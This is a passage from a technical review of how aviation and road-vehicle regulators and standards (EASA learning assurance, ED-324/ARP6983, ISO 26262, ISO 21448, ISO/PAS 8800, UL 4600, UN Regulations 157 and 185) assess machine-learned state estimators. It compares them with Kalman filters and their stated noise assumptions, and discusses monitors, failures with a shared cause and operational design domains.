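| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The evidence for such a system is stronger than any test on a sample. Christensen and colleagues argue that the system meets the European regulator's objectives on generalisation and verification however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the safety net larger.

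The guarantee requires that engineers have a complete table of correct answers and can divide the inputs into a finite grid. It covers only the grid points, and for inputs between them the system uses the nearest point. For distant intruders, neighbouring points are up to 8,000 feet apart. The full horizontal system would also have about 1.2 billion situations in each part, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

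A camera-based estimator meets neither condition. Nobody has a table of the correct position for every possible image, and no computer could go through every entry in one. The safety net also doesn't check its inputs. If an estimator gives the wrong distance to the other aircraft, the system's advice will be correct for that distance but may be wrong for the actual one. Safety nets can therefore support certification of a network that compresses a known function, but not of one that estimates an unknown state.

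### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a learned estimator fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 10 million trips. This is correct only if the monitor is equally reliable whenever the estimator fails. Both might depend on the same camera and do worse when the sun is low:

| | Share of trips | Estimator fails | Monitor misses a failure | Both |
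|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 99% | 0.00505% | 0.0505% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average over all trips | | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The average failure rates are still one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and the two components fail independently in each kind of light. But undetected failures are 25 times as common as the product of the two averages, and almost all of them occur in low sun. Forbidding trips in low sun would reduce the rate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ but would rule out 1% of trips.

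The multiplication also saves less testing than it seems to. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses fewer than one estimator failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures without a miss. If the estimator fails once in 10,000 trips, collecting that many failures takes 30 million trips, as many as engineers would need to test the whole system directly. They can inject faults instead, but then have to argue that the injected faults resemble real ones.

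A second copy of the same software does not help, because it will make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) reports that faults shared by identical copies are the main concern of this kind in nuclear control systems, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For an estimator, this probably means using a different sensor as well, since the same glare can mislead two different programs.

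### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor that checks ten estimates a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute trip. With one false alarm in 10,000 checks, the fallback takes over about 1.2 times per trip, although the estimator fails only once in 10,000 trips. If the fallback itself fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, it will do so about 12 times in a million trips, far more than the one in 10 million the designer hoped for. False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. Requiring more bad readings in a row before the fallback takes over reduces false alarms but adds delay, and in the lane example each extra reading adds 5 cm to the sideways error. F3269 advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not set one.

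Whether a simple fallback exists depends on the task. An aircraft at 200 feet can climb away with little information about its exact position, but a car on a motorway must keep tracking its lane until it has stopped, and stopping there is dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes returning to the most recently computed safe path as an alternative to using a verified backup controller, but a vehicle that has lost its position may be unable to follow that path. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the only fallback may be another network or a person.

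## What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities examine how a developer designed a system as well as how it performed in tests, because no affordable test could show that a system fails as rarely as airliners need. For conventional systems, two documents set out most of what the authorities expect. ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software. Both assume that people, not a training program, write the design.

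### Requirements and assumptions in conventional systems

Under ARP4754B, engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft and divide them among its systems, then among individual pieces of hardware and software. They check that each requirement is correct and complete (validation) and later that the product meets it (verification). They treat assumptions similarly. If they assume that a sensor in a landing system has a noise variance of at most 4 m², they have to write that down, tell everyone whose work depends on it and support it with data.

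DO-178C continues the chain inside the software, from high-level requirements through detailed ones to source code, so a reviewer can trace the 4 m² from the system's requirements to the line of code that sets R. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because code that doesn't trace to a requirement may do something unintended.

Some requirements come from the design itself. The designer of a Kalman filter may decide to reject readings with a NIS above 9, although no aircraft requirement sets such a limit. Engineers call this a derived requirement, and under DO-178C they must pass it to the system's safety assessors, who may notice that the filter could reject every reading if its motion model omits a force.

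The amount of evidence authorities ask for depends on how serious a failure could be. The table gives the usual limits for large aeroplanes. Its last column uses the rule of three to show how many failure-free hours a test would need.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
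| B | hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| C | major, such as much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| D | minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| E | none | no limit | none |

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains that engineers calculate such probabilities from hardware failures and do not quantify software reliability. For software, they rely on a development process that becomes stricter with each level.

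### The link that training breaks

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. The two bodies say that traceability is lost at the last step, because the design that a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The earlier steps, from aircraft requirements to training data and tests, can still be traced.

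Code coverage also stops being a useful measure, because processing a single image runs almost every line of a typical network's code, whether or not the output is correct.

EASA (2026) said in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe how a learned component behaves.

### Learning assurance

EASA asks for learning assurance, its term for evidence about the data, training and verification of a learned component. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, lists objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

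Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W. The idea came from its first project with Daedalean, in 2020. Based on the description by Cima and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Write and validate the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
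3. Choose the type of network, the loss and the performance to aim for.
4. Train networks and use the validation data to pick one.
5. Measure its performance on the test data.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check that the conversion has preserved its performance.
8. Check independently that the data and the earlier verification were complete.
9. Verify the finished component against its requirements.

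Conventional methods cover the first and last steps. If a network does badly in step 5, the developer may have to return to the data or the training. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, since the developer has now learned from it, and the developer may need a new one.

EASA also asks developers to choose performance measures that give an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. It does not ask for these probabilities for ordinary software. The request is sensible when nobody can read the design, but a probability measured on test images applies only to conditions like those in the images, so the developer also has to state those conditions.

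### Operational design domains and covariances

In Objective DA-03, EASA asks the developer to define the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain (ODD). For a landing camera, these might include the distance to the runway, the weather and the time of day. EASA also includes sensor properties, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Each parameter needs a range, and one range can depend on another. For example, a camera might work from 3 nautical miles away in clear air but only from 1 in haze.

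The ranges in an operational design domain (ODD) are stated assumptions that a reviewer can check one by one. They define where a performance claim holds but, unlike a noise covariance, do not specify how large the errors are.

| | Noise covariance | ODD range |
|---|---|---|
| Example | R = 4 m² | runway 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away |
| How a reviewer checks it | measures the sensor's errors | compares the range with the test data and the planned flights |
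| What happens if someone changes it | the filter's equations give a new gain and a new reported uncertainty | the network's output stays the same, but the aircraft may use it in different conditions |
| What it leaves out | the conditions in which the value is right | the size of the errors inside the range |

A careful developer states both. The camera network's error variance rose from 1 m² to 31 m² when the sun was low. If the developer adds the sun's height to the ODD and excludes low sun, R = 1 m² is correct for the filter, but the developer can do this only if somebody has noticed that the sun's height affects the error.

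EASA allows the developer to make the ODD narrower than the conditions the whole system will meet, so that it covers only those where the network performs well enough. It also suggests that the developer could stop refining the ODD once the network reaches the required performance. That is reasonable if the excluded conditions have something physical in common, such as fog. If the developer just excludes whatever conditions the network failed in during testing, the ODD resembles a tuned Q, because it fits one set of data and nobody can explain why its boundary is where it is. The aircraft also has to detect when it leaves the ODD, which is easy for distance but hard for most image properties.

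Objective DA-07 calls for validation of these parameters. EASA expects specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component to review whether the list is complete, whether the ranges are right and how the parameters depend on one another. This review relies on expert judgement similar to that behind the threat models in satellite navigation. However, the WAAS panel listed faults in equipment and physical conditions that its members understood, while reviewers of a network also have to guess which image features it relies on.

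EASA addresses one cause of the Ariane 5 failure, the reuse of software in conditions nobody had checked it for. Before reusing a trained network, a developer must compare the network's old and new operational design domains (ODDs).

### Data requirements and derived requirements

For a learned component, the data do much of the work that written equations do in a classical one. Objective DA-04 therefore asks for requirements on the data themselves, including:

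- their accuracy, resolution and format
- their origin and every later change to them
- the quality of the labels
- protection against corruption
- how completely and representatively they cover the ODD
- the independence of the training, validation and test sets

Most of these are easy to audit. A reviewer can pick one image and ask where it came from, who labelled it and how accurately they knew the aircraft's position. Independence needs more care. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the other sets. Read literally, that would let a developer train on one frame of a landing video and test on the nearly identical next frame. A reviewer should probably insist on separate runways for the test set, as Dario and colleagues did for their monitors.

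Completeness is the hardest item. EASA looked for practical methods through MLEAP, a two-year project by the risk consultancy Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the project's findings, which are the consortium's views and not EASA's. The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of them, so experts still had to interpret the results. Completeness is hard to measure partly because doing so requires knowing everything the data ought to contain.

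Learning assurance also produces derived requirements, which could include a limit on image blur, the choice of loss or the size to which the software shrinks each image. Objective DA-08 calls for evidence that the safety assessors have received all of these requirements, and DA-09 calls for evidence that someone has validated them and checked their effect on safety. This preserves a useful part of conventional practice, but it covers only decisions that people made. If the network has learned to find runways by the grass beside them, that rule is in the weights, and nobody can pass it on to the assessors.

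### Generalisation

A network that does well on its training images may do worse on new ones. EASA calls the difference the generalisation gap, and objective LM-04 asks for a numerical bound on it. One classical bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complex a family of models is. The gap is the difference between two error rates, each between 0 and 1. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is below 0.09, so a training error rate of 2% could rise to at most 11% in use.

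Large networks are far more complex. With d = 1,000,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.83, which is almost uninformative. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 120 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It had hoped that MLEAP would help. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

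In the meantime, EASA accepts bounds from a separate test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 10,000 independent test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. If the network makes no mistakes on those images, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the true rate.

A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.03% would allow about 32 wrong estimates in each hour of flight. A filter after the network could remove isolated errors, but successive errors often resemble each other. The test-set bound is mathematically valid, but on its own it provides far less evidence than is needed when a failure would be dangerous. It also holds only if the aircraft meets the same mixture of conditions as the test set.

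### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. Objectives LM-12 and LM-13 require tests of both. The robustness tests should include images from outside the operational design domain and inputs designed to fool the network.

For some networks, software can prove that small changes to a given image cannot move the estimate by more than a stated amount. Such a proof covers infinitely many variations of the image, which testing cannot do. But Galibert and colleagues found that most such properties are provable only locally, around one input. A proof for one image of a runway does not cover an image of the same runway taken an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

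With a classical filter, a reviewer can often work out how much a change in a reading will move the estimate without checking each reading separately. If the gain is 0.5, a 1 m change in the reading moves the estimate by 0.5 m, wherever the aircraft is.

### Coverage of the ODD

Tests should also cover the ODD, and for the network's performance, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of its parameters. If there are ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, they form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each. A few hundred well-chosen tests can cover all 4,500 combinations, but they could miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet runway and a short distance. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take 10 billion tests.

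EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness". In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that the way to demonstrate this "remains undetermined". They propose dividing the ODD into small cells, removing those that cannot matter and requiring at least one test in each remaining cell.

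The researchers tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Five quantities describe an encounter, and the full grid has 55 million cells. They reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's climb rate and ignoring the previous advice, then used physics to exclude more. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of at most 533 feet in 10 seconds. If a near collision means a separation below 100 feet, an encounter with more than 633 feet between the aircraft and 10 seconds left cannot become a near collision.

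They also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells. Existing simulations, with 1.97 million recorded states, covered only 2.62% of these cells. The low figure is unsurprising because the researchers had not planned those simulations for coverage. The method's main product is a list of the untested cells, which engineers can turn into new tests.

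The physical exclusions show how stated assumptions help an audit, since a reviewer can change the figure of 3,200 feet a minute and recalculate. The last exclusion is less convincing. Stefani and colleagues treat aircraft that are moving apart as non-critical, but a pilot can reverse direction, perhaps because the network gave wrong advice. In their first calculation, they assumed the aircraft could close the gap at full speed from any starting motion. A reviewer should probably restore the cells that this exclusion removes.

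Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage would still be weak evidence of correct behaviour, because one test in a cell shows only that someone has tested there. The problem is worse for a camera, because a single cell, such as clear weather at 1 nautical mile in the morning, contains every runway, surface and shadow that an aircraft might meet.

The complaint that some objectives cannot be verified has considerable support, some of it from EASA's own text. Until better methods exist, EASA is responding by restricting the uses it will accept.

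### Inside a landing network

Another approach is to recover some of the readability that learned estimators lack. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) start from DO-178C's position that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. They argue that an acceptable landing network should at least rely on the runway and not on incidental features such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator.

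Their network finds the four corners of a runway. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers searched these descriptions for recurring patterns and found 512, chosen so that a combination of eight could approximate almost any patch. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. They classed a pattern as content if it occurred about equally often in all four sources, and as style otherwise. The content patterns they show include runway edges and threshold markings.

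By Valentin and colleagues' measure, 82% of the network's final calculation relied on content. This is encouraging, but they point out that the score did not separate the better network from the worse one. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80% although its typical error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The method may also favour a high score. They set the dividing line at the median, so half the patterns count as content whatever the network has learned. Common patterns probably vary less between sources in relative terms, and also contribute more to the measure of reliance.

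The researchers then built a monitor that checks which patterns are active. Using only 34 of the 512, it could tell images with a runway from images without one, and given one of each, it would rank them correctly 96% of the time. Detecting whether a runway is present is much easier than recognising a wrong position estimate on an image that contains one. The researchers say that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, and nearly half of the better network's test images had errors of about that size or more.

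The study lets a reviewer inspect patterns inside the network, which is otherwise hard to do under EASA's guidance. However, a pattern lacks the value and unit of a stated assumption. If all four image sources show only clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies would count as content, and the reviewer would have no warning of this.

### The draft standard and its limit at level C

The joint committee's standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The August 2025 draft covers only networks that train on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. The developer must first assess what a failure could do, and cannot use the standard if the possible effects require an assurance level above C.

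EASA sets the same ceiling for now, citing limited operational experience with its guidance and the lack, as yet, of an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It also does not let developers lower the level of individual parts within a learned component, and it does not accept learning in flight.

KalmanNet could fall within these limits, since it trains on recordings with known states and its weights then stay fixed. The estimator of Sun and colleagues probably could not, because it adjusts a network's weights during operation. A learned estimator also could not be the only source of guidance for a descent to 200 feet in cloud, because misleading guidance there usually counts as hazardous, which calls for level B. It might contribute if an independent conventional system could catch its errors.

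Level C is also about the strictest level that testing can practically verify. A thousand aircraft could collect the necessary 300,000 hours by flying 300 hours each, but level B would require 30,000 hours each.

The draft standard treats the network and the processing of its data as a single "constituent" and applies conventional assurance to everything outside it. If a camera network feeds a Kalman filter, the filter's motion model, Q and R can stay under conventional assurance, which gives developers a reason to keep the learned part small. KalmanNet would be harder to divide into learned and conventional parts, because its learned gain compensates for errors in the written models.

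SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group's next meeting is on 7 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

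### Regulations in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. They contain general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal will apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

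EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. An aircraft operated this way would have no pilot on board to notice a wrong position, so its estimator would need stronger supporting evidence.

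The US FAA set out its approach in a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. It intends to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to draw on industry standards. It also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The roadmap is a plan and does not provide a means of certification. SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. If both authorities eventually recognise the finished standard, a developer could use much of the same evidence for each.

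## What road vehicle standards and regulators ask for

Road vehicle standards have no equivalent of aviation's level C ceiling for learned components. A manufacturer may use a neural network to estimate where a pedestrian is, provided the manufacturer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of these standards are voluntary. A manufacturer normally needs several because each covers a different source of danger, such as faults, poor performance or other drivers.

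### Faults and assumptions of use

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the hazard and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. For level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. As in aviation, no such target applies to software.

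Suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the company that installs the part has to check every assumption. If one is false, the companies must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose a supplier sells a Kalman filter on the assumption that the wheel-speed sensor's noise variance is at most 0.01 m²/s². If the carmaker measures 0.04, the supplier can change one entry in the measurement noise covariance matrix R and recalculate the filter's accuracy. The supplier of a learned estimator can state the same assumption but has no such entry to change, so the supplier and carmaker have to test the estimator with the carmaker's sensor and perhaps retrain it.

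### Performance limits and triggering conditions

A camera network that makes larger errors in low sun has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. It calls the network's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. Engineers following the standard look for such pairs and then improve the system, restrict its use or show that the risk is acceptable. They also set validation targets, such as a distance the vehicle must drive without a certain kind of dangerous event.

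The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and engineers have to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones. To find them, the designer of a classical filter can begin with its written assumptions and consider how each could fail. For example, the assumption of independent noise can fail on a street where reflected satellite signals persist for several seconds, and the motion model can fail on ice. The developer of a learned estimator has no such list and relies more on testing and on experience with similar networks.

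### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI in production vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its data, verify it and monitor it in service. The older standards still cover the analysis of hazards to the whole vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 contains no detailed list of properties that a safe network must have. ISO considers such a list impossible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, which serves as a safety case for the AI components. ISO published the document in December 2024 and already marks it as due for revision.

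### From missed stop signs to a test score

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the document to an example network that finds road signs in camera images. The network's output goes to a database that tracks objects and estimates their positions, so the network acts as a sensor for a larger estimator. The table shows what the developer writes down at each step.

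| Step | What the developer states | What replaces a sensor noise model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goal | permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | a tolerable rate of wrong outputs |
| Component requirements | detection in 95% of frames within 80 m, a limit on false signs, and position within 1.2 m | limits on errors, whatever causes them |
| Image checks | rejection of images that are too dark, noisy or damaged | a limit on noise in the input |
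| Metric | mean average precision of at least 0.90 | one average score |
| Conditions | ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs | a list of conditions in which the score must hold |
| Data | relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | examples of noisy images |
| Verification | tests on separate images, including extreme conditions | a measured tolerance to haze and similar changes |
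| Argument | claims linked to the evidence above | reasons why the evidence is sufficient |

The image check is the closest thing to a stated R. It lets the network's developer assume that noise stays below some level, and a rejected image can make the vehicle enter a safe state. But the check limits noise in the pixels, whereas R describes error in the measured position. Calculating one from the other requires running the network.

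The 95% requirement also doesn't specify how errors are related. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers the last 80 m to a sign in four seconds, during which a camera taking ten images a second captures the sign 40 times. If misses were independent, the car would find almost every sign. But a network also meets the requirement if it misses the same one sign in 20 in every image, perhaps because the paint has faded. A car that passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss 25 of them. The designer of a Kalman filter has to state the assumption that errors are independent, whereas here a reviewer has to notice that the assumption is missing. Hawkins says that the system's architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, and that specification would be a good place to address related errors.

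The requirement on false signs is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of frames must be free of false signs, which would allow six false signs a minute at ten frames a second. It could also mean that false signs count only if the network is more than 99% confident in them.

#### The metric

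Mean average precision combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. A high score does not guarantee that the network meets each requirement. Suppose a network finds 92% of the signs and never reports a false one. Its average precision of 0.92 is high enough to pass, but the network fails the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames.

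Position is a bigger problem, because the metric measures how much the network's box overlaps the true box, not how far away the sign is. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide appears 9.4 pixels wide at 80 m. A box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short still has an overlap score of 0.8, which many tests would count as correct. If the system judged distance from the width of that box, it would place the sign almost 10 m too far away, when the permitted error is 1.2 m. At 20 m, the same one-pixel mistake would shift the sign by about half a metre. A sensor noise model would make explicit how the error grows with distance, which the single 1.2 m limit does not.

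Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the metric, and asks for evidence that a box that fails the metric also fails the distance limit. For safety, the developer needs evidence of the reverse, that every box that fails the distance limit also fails the metric. Otherwise, a network could pass the metric with boxes that fail the distance limit, like the one above.

#### Data and verification

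The listed conditions form 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data on each viable one. Its dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Even one image of each class in every combination would require more than 74,000 images, although some combinations may be impossible. The developer makes up for a shortage of heavy-rain images by adding synthetic ones, and checks a random sample of these. An assessor should also ask whether synthetic rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

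The images were taken on German roads with a different camera from the vehicle's, while the vehicle is for British roads. The developer removes signs that Britain does not use, and considers the cameras comparable because they have the same resolution and similar performance. Any British signs missing from the images are still missing after this removal. The camera comparison is easier to strengthen, since an engineer could photograph the same test chart with both cameras and measure the noise.

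In the haze test, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level measures how strongly software altered the images, so someone has to relate it to visibility in metres before the vehicle can use it as a limit.

A reviewer can find all these problems by reading a short document, which is good evidence that written requirements help an audit even when the component is learned. The requirements state how large the errors may be and where the limits apply, but not what causes the errors.

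### Safety cases and field indicators

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American company UL first published in 2020, is built around a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many hazards and weaknesses, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard requires independent assessment but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance.

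The most useful idea in UL 4600 for estimators is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. If the developer claims that position errors exceed three reported standard deviations in fewer than one case in 1,000, vehicles with a more accurate reference system can keep checking this consistency in service by counting how often it happens. A rate of one in 200 would show that the claim is false, even if no vehicle had crashed. But UL 4600 leaves the choice of indicators largely to the developer, who could instead count only hard braking and collisions.

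### Assumptions about other road users

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers the assumptions about other road users that go into a vehicle's safety model. It lists the quantities that the model should include in common driving situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might change speed. It leaves the values to the developer, who has to state and justify them.

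One model that uses such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at Mobileye published in 2017. The minimum distance to a car in front is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the following car, ρ its response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking it can then rely on. The car in front travels at speed u and brakes at no more than c. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the distance is 22.0 m. A reviewer who thinks the front car could brake at 9 m/s² can recalculate and get 24.8 m.

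The formula takes the speed and distance of the front car as given. If the tracker reports 21 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s, the formula gives 19.4 m, which is 2.6 m too short. A developer can therefore document every assumption about other drivers and still calculate an unsafe distance because of an undocumented error in the estimator.

### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

A few road vehicle rules contain numbers that a reviewer can vary. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation's guidance uses a description of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions such a system should avoid when another car cuts in.

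| Part of the driver model | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement of the other car before the driver notices a risk | 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower. The model driver closes the gap by 11.5 m before braking, by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 m at full braking. The driver can therefore avoid a collision if the gap was at least 21 m when the other car had moved 0.375 m, and the automated system should avoid it too. If a regulator thought the delay should be 1 s instead of 0.75 s, the required gap would be 2.5 m longer.

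These values limit the estimator only indirectly. A system that brakes like the model driver has 1.15 s to detect the movement and react. If its computer and brakes take 0.5 s, the estimator can take the other 0.65 s. A system with a faster computer could therefore pass with a slower estimator.

The regulation's main text has a separate formula for cut-ins. When the other car enters the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. At ten images a second, the tracker gets about seven readings in that time. If each has an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a straight-line fit gives the sideways speed with a standard error of about 0.2 m/s. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the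 standard error is about 0.9 m/s, similar to the sideways speed of an ordinary lane change. The timing therefore implies a limit on sensor noise, but the regulation does not require manufacturers to state one.

### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum voted for rules covering automated driving more generally. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical rules because countries belong to different agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement, under which each country decides how to put the rules into its own law.

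The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified its members on 30 July that the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by late January 2027.

The safety case is central to the new draft rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, results from simulation, track and road tests, and a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting problems. The rules set general requirements, such as detecting relevant objects, but no numerical performance limits. Japan's representative, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

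An automated vehicle must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Regulation 157 gives that driver a delay of 0.75 s, but under the new rules the manufacturer may have to define the driver. A British proposal for the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, either with a reference driver or by judging the vehicle's behaviour. This suits cities better than a model written for motorway cut-ins, but it moves numbers such as the delay from a public regulation to a document that outsiders may never see.

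Simulation could bring a sensor noise model back into the evidence. Manufacturers must show that their virtual tests meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). To test a camera network in simulation, they must decide how rain, glare and the lens affect the image, and a reviewer can compare those choices with real recordings. But if the simulator gives the driving software perfect positions for every object, the test covers only the software's decisions. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of the software each simulation ran.

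In-service reporting may also miss a failing estimator. One proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes reportable system failures mainly as hardware failures and loss of computing capacity, but a network can become overconfident in fog without either. Another proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would include repeated failures to meet the driving requirements, so the overconfidence would become reportable once it visibly affected the driving.

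Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, welcomes the regulation's technology-neutral approach. This approach lets manufacturers use better methods as they appear, and it also lets them replace a Kalman filter with a neural network without facing different requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on automated driving has asked for time to amend the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029.

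### EU type approval

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an authority to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

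The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology where these are available. The manufacturer also sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, fog and light intensity. As in aviation, these boundaries do not give the size of the estimator's errors.

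The application form has entries for a list of sensors, an outline of the software architecture, an explanation of how the manufacturer determined the system's logic, and the uncertainty of the validation results. It has no entry for the uncertainty that the estimator outputs while driving. A manufacturer could therefore complete the form without revealing that this uncertainty often fails a consistency test, as it did for the Mercedes-Benz tracker. An authority could still ask for the test result.

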